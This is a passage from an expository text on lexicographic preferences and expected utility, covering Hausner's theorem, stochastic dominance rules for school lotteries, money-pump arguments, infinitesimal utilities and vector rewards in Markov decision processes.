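Cho also describes rules that lie between stochastic dominance and the downward rule. A top-*k* rule compares the first *k* rows, and a lottery wins if it is ahead in at least one of them and behind in none. If the rows conflict, the pair stays unranked. If they all tie, the rule continues down the remaining rows one at a time. With four outcomes and *k* equal to 2, (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4) beats (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0) because it is ahead on the best outcome and on the best two together. Stochastic dominance leaves that pair unranked because the first lottery is behind on the best three. Such a rule suits someone who cares much more about the top two outcomes than about the rest. When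 *k* is 1 it is the downward rule, and when *k* covers every row it is stochastic dominance. Similar rules start from the bottom, and the upward rule is one of them.

### Independence without continuity

Both lexicographic rules satisfy independence. Mixing P and Q half and half with a guaranteed place at c gives (0.25, 0, 0.75) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). This halves every difference in the table without changing its sign, so the downward rule still picks the first lottery and the upward rule the second. The same reasoning works for any third lottery and any proportion, as long as P and Q keep some weight.

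Both rules violate continuity, which requires some mixture of a and c to be exactly as good as b. Neither rule ever ranks two different lotteries as equally good. Under the downward rule, the mixture is better than b at any positive chance of a and worse at zero. Under the upward rule, it is worse than b at any chance of a below 1 and better at 1.

With only two outcomes, both rules rank lotteries by the chance of the better outcome. This is expected utility with utilities 1 and 0, which satisfies continuity, so continuity can fail only when there are at least three outcomes. Cho notes that Hausner's vectors of expected utilities can represent both rules.

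### The rules as limits of expected utility

Although no utility function reproduces either rule exactly, some come close. Cho (2013), in a later version of *Probabilistic Assignment*, gives the outcomes utilities 1, α, α² and so on, with α between 0 and 1. For P and Q,

expected utility of P = 0.5 + 0.5α²

expected utility of Q = 0.4 + 0.6α

difference = 0.1 × (1 − α) × (1 − 5α).

P therefore ranks higher when α is below 1/5. This is equivalent to the earlier cut-off of 1/6, because if we rescale the utilities so that a gets 1 and c gets 0, b gets α/(1 + α), which is below 1/6 exactly when α is below 1/5.

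The argument works for any two different lotteries. Let *d* be the difference between their probabilities of the best outcome on which they differ. The lottery more likely to give that outcome gains *d* times the outcome's utility. The most it can lose on worse outcomes is the utility of the next outcome, which is α times as large. Expected utility agrees with the downward rule whenever α is below *d*.

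How small α has to be depends on the pair of lotteries, so no single value works for all of them. When α is 0.01, the student prefers a guaranteed place at b to a gamble that gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of a and otherwise c, but the downward rule ranks the gamble higher.

For the upward rule, Cho uses the mirror-image utilities −α², −α and −1 for a, b and c. After rescaling, b gets 1/(1 + α), which is above one half for every α, so Q beats P. When the choice is between b for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of c, these utilities favour the gamble if α is above 1/9 and b if it is below. As α shrinks further, b also beats gambles with smaller risks of c.

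The downward rule is the limit as *v* falls to 0, and the upward rule is the limit as *v* rises to 1. Setting *v* to exactly 0 would make b and c equally good, which contradicts the student's list. The downward rule agrees with the list because it uses the chance of b to break ties on the chance of a.

*Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) uses a number *r* to measure how far someone is from the downward limit. It sets the worst outcome's utility to 0 and requires each outcome to be worth at most *r* times any better one. In one of its examples, an agent faces the lotteries (3/4, 0, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). As with P and Q, dominance does not rank the pair, the downward rule picks the first and the upward rule picks the second. But here the first has the higher expected utility whenever *v* is below 3/4. A student who finds b half as good as a would agree with the downward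 rule in this case and with the upward rule on P and Q.

### Reasons for choosing one rule over another

The downward rule fits a strong attachment to the best outcome, for instance if a is the only school that teaches the subject the student wants to study. The upward rule fits fear of the worst, for instance if c is a school where the student has been bullied. An expected-utility student can have these attitudes too. One who wants a very badly has a *v* close to 0 and also picks P. Under the lexicographic rules, however, any difference in the probability of a, or of c under the upward rule, decides the choice, no matter how small it is.

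Schulman and Vazirani (2012), in *Allocation of Divisible Goods under Lexicographic Preferences*, give two reasons for studying the downward rule: it ranks all pairs of lotteries, and it is the limit of very strong preferences. The first is convenient for the modeller but is not evidence about the student's preferences, and the upward rule also ranks all pairs. The second reason is better, but it supports using the rule only for people with very strong preferences.

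Lahiri offers a reason based on regret. Option A gives a 20% chance of 40 dollars and an 80% chance of 10 dollars, while option B gives a 10% chance of 40 dollars and a 90% chance of 10 dollars. Someone who picks B and then finds that the 40 dollars are not available may regret passing up the better chance of getting them. In Lahiri's setting, both amounts may turn out to be available at once. If each option instead pays exactly one of the two amounts, A stochastically dominates B, so the upward rule also picks A and the example does not favour either lexicographic rule.

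The pairwise comparison rule, which Becker and colleagues study, ranks P and Q the other way. It selects the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome when we draw from both independently. They note that someone who follows it would regret the choice less often than if they had picked the other lottery. P does better than Q only if P gives a and Q gives b, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Q does better whenever P gives c, which has probability 0.5. The rule therefore selects Q.

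Pairwise comparison also completes stochastic dominance, so the two lexicographic rules are not the only ways to do it. Its drawback is that it can be cyclic when there are four or more outcomes. Take three lotteries over outcomes a, b, c and d, from best to worst:

- X gives a with probability 0.6 and d with 0.4.
- Y gives b for certain.
- Z gives a with probability 0.4 and c with 0.6.

X beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4, and Y beats Z by the same margin. But Z beats X by 0.4 to 0.36, because Z is better whenever X gives d, and X is better only when X gives a and Z gives c. The lexicographic rules cannot produce such a cycle. The downward rule ranks them X, Z, Y from best to worst, and the upward rule ranks them Y, Z, X.

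An axiom can also single out the downward rule. Cho considers an axiom that applies when someone prefers one lottery to another that gives a higher chance of some outcome. It requires the preferred lottery to give a higher chance of something even better. This rules out preferring Q to P, because P gives the higher chance of a and nothing is better than a. Cho proves that if an extension satisfies this axiom and never ties two different lotteries, the downward rule agrees with all its comparisons. A mirror-image axiom about worse outcomes does the same for the upward rule. But the first axiom also forbids the student from preferring b for certain to a lottery that gives a with a one-in-a-million chance and c otherwise. Anyone who finds the downward rule's choice there unreasonable has the same reason to reject the axiom.

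Stochastic dominance is cautious in that it avoids comparisons the ranking does not support, whereas the upward rule is cautious about bad outcomes. This makes dominance useful where strengths of preference may not exist. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers people who are unsure which moral theory is right, when some theories seem only to rank options. We cannot multiply a rank by a probability to get an expectation, but we can still add up the chances of reaching each rank or better. Because dominance avoids unsupported comparisons, it does not rank pairs such as P and Q.

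### What the ranking leaves open

The order a, b, c does not determine whether *v* is above or below 1/6, or whether the student has a *v* at all. Treating the student as downward or upward lexicographic therefore adds an assumption about attitudes to chance, as does treating the three schools as equally spaced, with *v* at one half.

We can sometimes compare two lotteries without assuming that any risk of c, however small, is decisive. Suppose we know only that the step from c to b matters at least as much to the student as the step from b to a. Then *v* is at least one half, and Q is better than P. This is a case of second-order stochastic dominance, which *Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* (2017) describes as agreement among all increasing utility functions whose steps never get larger as outcomes improve.

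The rules also rank lotteries differently when the ranking of outcomes is itself lexicographic, as it is for the worker with four possible results of a year abroad. Under the downward rule, this worker takes the offshore job at any risk of injury short of certainty, because only that job offers a chance of coming home unhurt with 50,000 euros.

The upward rule keeps the worker in the office, but it does not always put safety first. Suppose that two other jobs each pay 10,000 euros if the worker is unhurt. The first has a 2% risk of injury and also pays 10,000 euros if the worker is injured. The second has a 10% risk of injury and pays 50,000 euros if the worker is injured. The upward rule picks the second job, although it is five times as likely to injure the worker, because that job never leads to the worst of the four outcomes, injury with 10,000 euros. A worker who first compares the total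 chance of injury picks the first job.

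## Comparing lotteries by a vector of expected utilities

A worker who looks first at the total chance of injury needs two numbers for each job, the chance of coming home unhurt and the expected savings. These are (0.98, 10,000) for the first job just described and (0.9, 14,000) for the second. Both numbers are expected utilities. The chance of coming home unhurt is the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome in which the worker is unhurt and 0 to every outcome in which the worker is injured. Expected savings are the expected value of a utility function that equals savings.

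Lexicographic expected utility extends this to any number of levels. Each level has its own utility function, so each lottery has a vector (an ordered list) of expected utilities, and the agent compares these vectors lexicographically.

### Hausner's theorem

Hausner proved that an agent ranks lotteries in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Continuity, the remaining axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, only affects how many levels the agent needs. One level is enough if continuity holds; otherwise, Blume and colleagues state that an agent facing *n* outcomes may need several levels, but never more than *n* − 1.

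The theorem covers any rule that puts a constraint first. For example, an investor may minimise the probability of ruin and then, among gambles with the same probability of ruin, maximise expected wealth. Blume and colleagues represent this rule with a first-level utility of 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else. Another investor may maximise the probability of reaching some target wealth and use ordinary expected utility to break ties. Chipman suggested this rule to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A ticket may be a household's only chance of becoming rich, so buying it is better at the first level. Insuring the house hardly ever affects that chance, so the household chooses by expected utility at the second level, and a cautious household insures.

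Extra levels do not help explain the Allais paradox, because those choices violate independence. If winning nothing has utility 0 at every level, someone who prefers the sure million must have a larger vector for an 11% chance of 1 million than for a 10% chance of 5 million, and so must choose the 11% chance when offered those two lotteries. Blume and colleagues describe a rule by Itzhak Gilboa that fits the paradox, but it weakens independence as well as continuity. It compares the worst outcomes first, which favours the sure million, and breaks ties with a combination of the worst outcome and expected utility.

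### Why the vector exists

Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof for finitely many outcomes, and three outcomes are enough to show how it works. We can use the student's schools a, b and c. Their chances add up to 1, so the chances of a and b determine the lottery. Switching from one lottery to another changes these two chances by amounts (x, y), which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. For example, switching from Q, with chances (0.4, 0.6, 0), to P, with chances (0.5, 0, 0.5), gives the arrow (0.1, −0.6).

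Independence implies that only an arrow's direction matters, not its length or starting point. Suppose the arrow from Q to P points the same way as the arrow from S to R and is twice as long. Then mixing one third of P with two thirds of S gives the same lottery as mixing one third of Q with two thirds of R. If the student preferred P to Q but did not prefer R to S, independence would make the first mixture better than the second, which is impossible because they are the same lottery.

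We can therefore sort directions into improvements, ties and losses. The sum of two improvements is an improvement, because mixing two better lotteries gives a better mixture. The improvements form a convex cone, a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. The cone does not contain the zero arrow, since no lottery is better than itself.

A convex set that does not contain the origin lies on one side of some line through the origin, although it may touch the line. We can write the line as v₁x + v₂y = 0, with the signs chosen so that no improvement makes the left side negative. If we give a, b and c the utilities v₁, v₂ and 0, no improvement lowers expected utility. Moreover, every direction that raises expected utility is an improvement. It cannot be a loss, because its opposite would then be an improvement that lowers expected utility. It cannot be a tie, because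 subtracting enough of it from an improvement would produce another improvement that lowers expected utility.

Only comparisons along the line remain. If both directions along it are ties, the student maximises expected utility. If one direction is an improvement, it gives a second utility function, which breaks the ties left by the first. With more outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and we repeat the argument inside it. With *n* outcomes, we start with n − 1 dimensions and lose at least one at each step, so n − 1 levels are enough.

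The downward rule compares the chance of the best outcome first, so its line is vertical. The improvements are all arrows to the right of the line, plus those that point straight up, and the vector is (chance of a, chance of b). For the upward rule, the line consists of the changes that leave the chance of c the same.

The line can also lie anywhere in between. Suppose a student has first-level utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for schools a, b and c, and breaks ties by the chance of a. The student prefers a coin flip between a and c to a guaranteed place at b, but would choose b if the chance of a fell to 49.9999%. No mixture of a and c is exactly as good as b, so continuity fails even though no school is infinitely better than another. Nakamura's *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (2000) gives a similar example with money. An agent prefers the gamble with the higher average and, if the averages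 tie, the one with the smaller variance. The two utility functions are *x* and −*x*², because when two gambles have the same average, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller average square. This agent prefers a sure 50 euros to a coin flip for 100, but prefers the coin flip if the prize rises by one cent.

### What a level is

The geometric proof produces levels but does not show what separates one from the next. Fishburn (1971), in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, found these levels in preference intervals. A preference interval is the set of all lotteries that rank between two given lotteries, inclusive.

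Following Fishburn, Nakamura builds a scale on each interval by giving the top lottery 1 and the bottom one 0. A lottery in between gets the number λ at which a mixture giving the top lottery with probability λ, and the bottom one otherwise, changes from worse to better than it. For the worker who puts health first, on the interval from injured with 10,000 euros to unhurt with 50,000, "unhurt with 10,000" gets 1, the same as the top, because it beats every mixture that carries any risk of injury. This scale is too coarse to measure money, but a scale on the interval from "unhurt with 10,000" to "unhurt with 50,000" can measure it.

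Intervals belong to the same level if the agent trades them against each other at some finite rate. McCarthy and colleagues define the interval from *y* up to *x* as being on a higher level than the interval from *t* up to *s* if even the smallest chance of getting *x* rather than *y* outweighs an almost certain chance of getting *s* rather than *t*. For the worker, a one-in-a-million chance of being unhurt rather than injured outweighs an almost certain gain of 40,000 euros. If the worker's second-level utility equals savings, all gains of money are on one level, because the worker trades them at a finite rate. For example, a 76% chance of gaining 10,000 euros outweighs a 24% chance of gaining 30,000, but a 74% chance of the smaller gain does not outweigh a 26% chance of the larger one.

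McCarthy and colleagues prove that the shortest vector representing an agent's preferences has exactly one entry for each of these classes. The agent's preferences over lotteries therefore determine the number of levels. Preferences over sure outcomes do not, since any ranking of eight options can be written as a list of three yes-or-no questions.

### One extra death in a million

Suppose three gambles carry a risk of death and pay the survivors:

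| Gamble | Risk of death | Payment | Vector (survival, expected payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 euros | (0.99, 99) |
| B | 1% | 50 euros | (0.99, 49.5) |
| C | 1.0001% | 1,000,000 euros | (0.989999, 989,999) |

An agent who puts survival first ranks the lotteries A, B, C. A and B tie on survival, so the payment decides between them. C is last because it adds one death per million people who take it, and the agent doesn't weigh the million euros against that risk. An expected-utility maximiser who values each euro equally would choose C over A unless they valued their life at about 990 billion euros or more.

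Continuity fails here as it did for the worker who refused the offshore job at any risk. Surviving with 50 euros has the vector (1, 50). A gamble with a 99.9999% chance of surviving with 100 euros and otherwise death has the vector (0.999999, 99.9999), which ranks lower because its first number is below 1. The same is true for any chance of survival below 100%. If survival is certain, the vector is (1, 100), which ranks above (1, 50).

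### Which numbers mean something

An ordinary utility function is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. A vector leaves more freedom. With two levels, another vector represents the same preferences if and only if

new u₁ = a × u₁ + e

new u₂ = c × u₁ + d × u₂ + f

where *a* and *d* are positive and *c*, *e* and *f* can be any numbers. With more levels, each one may similarly absorb any multiple of the levels above it. If we arrange the multipliers in a square table with a row for each new level, the entries above the diagonal are all zero and those on the diagonal are positive. Mathematicians call such a table a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal.

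Adding a multiple of a higher level to a lower one doesn't change the agent's preferences, because the agent compares lotteries on the lower level only when they tie on every higher level, and the added amounts are then equal. For example, if we add a trillion times the survival probability to the expected payments of A, B and C, the second-level numbers become 990,000,000,099 for A, 990,000,000,049.5 for B and 989,999,989,999 for C. C had by far the largest second-level number and now has the smallest, but the agent's preferences are the same.

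Second-level utilities therefore have no meaning when we compare lotteries that differ on the first level. In the ruin example, Blume and colleagues give ruin a second-level utility of −1, but −1,000,000 would represent the same preferences. Ratios of second-level differences are meaningful if each difference is between lotteries that tie on the first level. If the step from 10,000 to 20,000 euros is a third as large as the step from 20,000 to 50,000 in one vector, it is a third as large in every vector that represents the same preferences.

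### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem leaves the number of levels open. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives conditions under which there are exactly two. One outcome must be so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Completeness, transitivity and independence must hold for all lotteries, and continuity must hold for lotteries that exclude this outcome. The agent must also prefer some of the remaining outcomes to others.

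Any lottery then splits into a probability of safety and a lottery over safe outcomes. For example, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of death, a 1/2 chance of *x* and a 1/6 chance of *y* is safe with probability 2/3 and, if safe, gives *x* with probability 3/4 and *y* with probability 1/4. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the agent compares the probabilities of safety first and, if they tie, the lotteries over safe outcomes.

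If two lotteries have the same probability of safety, independence lets us remove the equal chances of death and compare what is left. If one lottery is safe with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.98, both have at least a 1% chance of death. Removing that 1% from each leaves one lottery with no risk of death and one with some risk, and by assumption the one with no risk is better.

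The agent's utilities are (−1, 0) for the infinitely bad outcome and (0, u) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility *u*. Averaging them gives the vector of a lottery:

(probability of safety − 1, probability of safety × expected utility if safe).

Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, but the formula in their proof multiplies this by the probability of safety. For gamble A, the product is 99, not 100. The ranking is the same either way, because the second entry matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal. But only the product is an expected utility, which for a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries must be the average of their expected utilities. Suppose one lottery guarantees survival and pays nothing, and another gives a 50% chance of surviving with 100 euros. Their average payments given survival are 0 and 100 euros, but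 the mixture's is 33.33 euros, not 50. The products are 0 and 50, and the mixture's is 25, the average of the two.

The theorem treats all infinitely bad outcomes as equally bad. It therefore does not cover a worker who puts health first but would still rather be injured with 50,000 euros than with 10,000. A two-level vector can also represent that worker's preferences, and Hausner's theorem covers this case.

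Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves a similar result for several infinitely good outcomes, each infinitely better than everything below it. The proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only for the ordinary outcomes, then adds the infinitely good outcomes one at a time. If the next one has probability *p*, the new vector is *p* followed by the old vector multiplied by 1 − *p*. Herzberg's examples include a commander who would risk nearly everything to win a war, and Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs all earthly goods.

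### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, a finite vector may not be long enough. Suppose a student ranks an endless list of schools from the best down and uses the downward rule. The step from the second school to the first infinitely outweighs the step from the third to the second, and so on down the list, so the student needs infinitely many levels. In 1952, Hausner and J. G. Wendel published a theorem about ordered vector spaces that applies to such cases. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) connects it to Hahn's embedding theorem, an algebraic result about ordered groups.

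Fishburn added an axiom that keeps the number of levels finite. Nakamura objected that this axiom does not refer directly to the agent's preferences, and replaced it with one that limits chains of lotteries in which each step down infinitely outweighs the next. If an agent has at most *n* levels, such a chain can have at most *n* steps. If *n* is 1, Nakamura's axiom reduces to ordinary continuity.

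There may be no first level. Suppose there is an endless list of prizes, each infinitely better than the one before. An agent can compare any two lotteries with finitely many prizes by looking at the best prize whose probability differs between them. But no prize is the best, so no level comes first. McCarthy and colleagues prove that levels can come in any order, including this one.

This freedom shrinks once a single lottery can have infinitely many prizes. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends independence to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. If we replace every part of such a mixture with something at least as good, the mixture must not get worse, and it must get strictly better if any part with positive probability does. Russell motivates this with Leonard Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won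 the next election and also if the Democrats won, and therefore buys it without knowing who will win. The same reasoning seems just as good with infinitely many possibilities.

The extended axiom implies that no lottery can be better than every one of its own prizes. Suppose G were such a lottery. Replacing each prize in G with a ticket for G itself would improve every prize, so the new lottery must be better than G. But a lottery that always gives a ticket for G is the same as G, and G cannot be better than itself.

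This rules out the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 euros with probability 1/2, 4 euros with probability 1/4, 8 euros with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected payment is infinite, so an agent who valued each euro equally would prefer it to any of its prizes. The axiom also rules out an endless list of prizes, each infinitely better than the last, because a lottery with a chance of every prize would be better than each of them. Russell proves that preferences satisfy the extended axiom exactly when they can be represented by a vector whose entries stay within fixed bounds and whose levels are ordered so that any two different vectors have a first level at which they differ. The vector may still be infinitely long.

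An agent can thus be lexicographic about death and satisfy the extended axiom, provided that the value of money levels off, as it does in the function m/(m + 10,000). Russell concludes that the axiom protects agents from puzzles about unbounded utilities, such as the St. Petersburg lottery, but not from puzzles about infinite utilities, such as Pascal's wager. Giving up continuity does not solve the St. Petersburg puzzle, although some philosophers have suggested that it might.

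### Incomplete preferences

An agent may also leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. Suppose a worker puts health first but cannot decide how to weigh savings against free time. Two vectors describe this worker's preferences, (health, savings) and (health, free time). A safer job is better on both vectors. If two jobs are equally safe but one offers more pay and less free time, the worker leaves them unranked.

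McCarthy and colleagues prove that if preferences are transitive and satisfy independence, there is a collection of vectors such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every vector in the collection ranks it at least as high. For example, stochastic dominance over three schools needs two vectors with one entry each, one giving the chance of a and the other the chance of a or b. An earlier version by Fishburn uses a single vector, which is always larger for a strictly better lottery. But a lottery can have a larger vector without being strictly better, so the vector does not show which pairs the agent leaves unranked.

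### Does rationality require continuity?

McCarthy and colleagues question continuity with the example of a person who could gain a dollar, stay in a comfortable situation, or be tortured to death. Continuity requires this person to accept some positive chance of torture for the sake of a dollar, and they think that refusing is at least permissible. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with socks. Under continuity, anyone who prefers green socks to red ones would have to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones. The post suggests reading the four axioms as covering only preferences strong enough to matter in a given context, with a second utility function for socks that it says would rarely be used.

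Another motive comes from ethics. Some philosophers want to keep most of John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which ranks populations by expected total welfare, but reject what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. That conclusion is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. McCarthy and colleagues note that dropping continuity is a natural way to do both.

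They also argue that continuity conflicts with incomplete preferences. They consider two continuity conditions that both seem harmless. The first requires that if *x* is better than *y*, it remains better after we mix in a small enough chance of anything else. The second requires that if every mixture of *x* and *y* is better than *z*, however little of *x* it contains, then *y* is at least as good as *z*. For transitive preferences that satisfy independence, the two conditions together imply completeness. Anyone who thinks that a reasonable person can leave some options unranked must therefore reject one of them. This does not refute continuity for agents who rank everything. Stochastic dominance, which leaves some lotteries unranked, violates the first condition. The lottery R, with chances (0.5, 0.5, 0), dominates P, with chances (0.5, 0, 0.5), but both give the same chance of a. Mixing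 any chance of b into R lowers its chance of a below 0.5, so it no longer dominates P.

Defenders of the other axioms often use money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it certain to be worse off than if it had refused them all. For example, an agent who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and who starts with z, will pay a little to trade it for y, then for x, then for z again, and end up with the original item and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson builds money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence.

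Lexicographic agents are immune to money pumps. Every trade such an agent accepts raises its vector of expected utilities or leaves it the same, so no series of trades can bring it back to the original item with less money. Adding chance events between trades doesn't help the exploiter either, because by independence, a swap that the agent will want after a coin lands heads also improves the whole gamble before the toss. Gustafsson accepts that an agent who follows the upward rule violates continuity but cannot be forced into a sure loss.

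Gustafsson therefore uses a weaker principle against such agents. Suppose an agent who puts survival first has 100 euros and faces a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. The agent will pay 50 euros to remove the risk, because (1, 50) ranks above any vector whose first component is below 1. The agent would pay the same to remove any smaller risk. The exploiter collects a fixed sum and gives almost nothing in return, which Gustafsson considers arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. Similarly, an agent who regards some outcome as infinitely good will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of it. Gustafsson grants that a ban on near-exploitation may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses, but still finds it compelling.

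The natural reply is that if death is infinitely worse than losing 50 euros, removing any risk of death is worth the money. Gustafsson answers that such an agent would pay any finite amount for any reduction in risk, however small, and calls this fanatical. An agent with 1,000 euros who faced 20 risks of death, each one in a trillion and removable for 50 euros, would spend everything to raise its chance of survival by 20 trillionths. But Gustafsson also concedes that infinite differences in preference may justify this behaviour, so the argument is compelling only for agents who have no rationally permissible differences of that kind. The two sides disagree about whether such differences are permissible, so the near-pump vividly illustrates a drawback of lexicographic preferences but does not show that they are incoherent.

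## Using one number instead of a vector

Most methods for planning and learning maximise a single number. To put safety first, engineers therefore often multiply the probability of safety by a large weight and add the other rewards. This score reproduces the lexicographic choice in some settings but not in others.

### How large the weight must be

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes, and each dangerous crossing carries a 10% risk of an accident. Route A has one crossing and an expected reward of 1. Route B has two crossings, so its risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and its expected reward is 50. A lexicographic agent that puts safety first picks A. An agent that maximises

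W × (probability of safety) + expected reward

scores A at 0.9W + 1 and B at 0.81W + 50. It picks A only if 0.09W is larger than 49, so W must be above 49/0.09, or about 544.

For a finite list of choices, multiplying the first-level value by a large enough weight and adding the second-level value gives one number that reproduces the whole lexicographic ranking. Any weight above *R*/*d* is large enough, where *R* is the range of the second level and *d* is the smallest non-zero gap between choices on the first.

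A third route, C, has a risk of 10.1% and an expected reward of 40. With a weight of 600, A scores 541, B scores 536 and C scores 579.4, so the agent picks C. Adding C reduces the smallest gap in risk from 0.09 to 0.001, which raises R/d to 49,000. A weight just above 39,000 would be enough, because A and C differ by only 39 in reward. R/d can be larger than necessary because it combines the largest difference in reward with the smallest gap in risk, even if they belong to different pairs of routes.

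### No weight works for every lottery

No finite weight W on safety reproduces the lexicographic agent's preferences over all lotteries. For example, an agent might choose between a safe trip with a reward of 1 and a lottery that gives an accident and no reward with probability *p*, and otherwise a safe trip with a reward of 50. The lexicographic agent prefers the safe trip whenever *p* is above zero. The weighted agent scores the two options W + 1 and (1 − p) × (W + 50), so it prefers the lottery whenever *p* is below 49/(W + 50). This threshold is about 7.5% when W is 600 and about 1 in 20,000 when W is a million. It is above zero for every finite W, so the two agents always disagree for some values of *p*.

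Allowing only fractions as probabilities does not help, because every such range contains a fraction. With this restriction, there are only countably many lotteries over these outcomes, so some utility function represents the agent's ranking. But it cannot be an expected utility, because the agent still violates continuity.

When an agent has infinitely many options, there may also be no finite weight that reproduces the lexicographic choice, even for a single decision. Suppose an agent can choose any point (x, y) on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with *x* as the first level. The lexicographic choice is (1, 0), the only point where *x* is 1. The score Wx + y is highest at the point on the circle where *y* is x/W, so the weighted agent always chooses a point with *x* below 1. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that a lexicographic optimum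 is always an extreme point, meaning that it is not a mixture of other available points. In the circle example, (1, 0) is an extreme point, but no finite weight selects it. If the available points form a polygon, a finite weight does exist, because we can apply R/d to the corners.

### Ranked lists and rounded probabilities

The same reasoning applies to a student who ranks schools a, b and c and follows the downward rule. No single set of utilities works for all lotteries, but one set works if every probability is a multiple of 1/N for a fixed N. For example, if a school draws four applicants in random order, there are 24 equally likely orders, so every applicant's chances are multiples of 1/24.

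Utilities of 1, α and α² rank two lotteries the same way as the downward rule if α is less than the difference between their probabilities of the best outcome on which they differ. That difference is now at least 1/N, so any α below 1/N works for every pair. The mirror-image utilities −α², −α and −1 reproduce the upward rule under the same condition.

Suppose N is 10 and α is 0.09. A lottery with a 10% chance of a and a 90% chance of c has an expected utility of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 0.107, which is more than the 0.09 for a guaranteed place at b. The downward rule also ranks the lottery above b. If the chance of a were 5%, which is not a multiple of 1/10, the lottery's expected utility would be about 0.058. This is less than the utility of b, but the downward rule would still rank the lottery higher.

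Longer lists need very small numbers. With ten applicants there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so the tenth school's utility would be below 10⁻⁵⁹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding this number to 1 would give exactly 1.

### Infinitesimal numbers

We can also keep a single number but enlarge the number system to include an infinitesimal ε, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. We then score each route by its probability of safety plus ε times its expected reward, which amounts to giving safety an infinite weight relative to reward. A scores 0.9 + ε, B scores 0.81 + 50ε, and C scores 0.899 + 40ε. A has the highest score because its lead over C, its closest competitor, is 0.001 − 39ε, which is positive.

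Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, asks how many new numbers we need. The smallest system that contains ε and the real numbers, and in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, consists of ratios of polynomials in ε, such as (2 + ε)/(1 − 3ε²). One such ratio is larger than another if it is larger for every small enough positive real value of ε. We therefore compare two polynomials lexicographically, first by their constant terms, then by their coefficients of ε, then by those of ε², and so on.

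Mathematicians also use a much larger system, the hyperreal numbers. Its construction needs a rule that classifies every set of whole numbers as either large or negligible. If we split the whole numbers into a thousand sequences, such as 7, 1007, 2007 and so on, the rule must classify exactly one of them as large. Hammond finds this too counter-intuitive for decision theory.

A number of this kind comes with rules for multiplication and division, which a vector lacks. Hammond wants these rules for probabilities because game theorists often need to consider events that players regard as impossible. Suppose a plan fails at step one with probability ε and, if it gets past that step, fails at step two with probability ε². Multiplying gives a probability of (1 − ε) × ε² for failure at step two. If we then learn that the plan failed, dividing gives a probability of 1/(1 + ε − ε²) that it failed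 at step one, which is infinitesimally below 1. If both failures had probability zero, we could not divide, and we could not tell which failure was more likely.

Infinitesimals also restore a form of continuity. Suppose an agent who puts survival first assigns utility 0 to death and 1 + *m*ε to surviving with *m* euros. A sure 50 euros is then exactly as good as a gamble that pays 100 euros but kills the agent with probability 50ε/(1 + 100ε), although no real-valued probability of death would make the two equally good.

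A number system enlarged with infinitesimals can represent the same preferences as a vector does. Hammond shows that each expected utility is a sum of multiples of 1, ε, ε² and so on, for an infinitesimal ε, and that comparing two of these sums is the same as comparing their coefficients lexicographically. Hammond's infinitesimals are in the probabilities, while the utilities are ordinary real numbers. Where probabilities are known, Hammond sees no good reason to depart from standard expected utility. Other theorists, including Chipman, have used infinitesimals in utility theory.

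### Choosing step by step

A delivery robot makes many decisions on each trip, and each one affects the next. The standard model of such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that earlier steps make no further difference. A reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually below 1, so later rewards count less. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

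Shakerinava and colleagues derive vector rewards for such processes from axioms about preferences. Their outcomes are sequences of events, such as picking up a parcel, crossing a road and delivering the parcel. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to completeness, transitivity and independence. It requires that putting the same event in front of two lotteries over sequences either keep their order or, if the event is final, make all lotteries tie. They prove that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility vector with

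u(event, then the rest) = r(event) + Γ(event) × u(the rest).

Here *r* is a vector of rewards, with one entry for each level. Γ is a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal or, for a final event, a matrix of zeros. With two levels, and for an event that is not final, the formula becomes

u₁ = r₁ + a × u₁(the rest)

u₂ = r₂ + c × u₁(the rest) + d × u₂(the rest)

where *a* and *d* are positive and *c* can be any number. The matrix comes from Hausner's theorem. If an event keeps the order of everything that follows it, the utilities before and after adding the event represent the same preferences. They can therefore differ only by the kind of transformation that leaves a lexicographic ranking unchanged.

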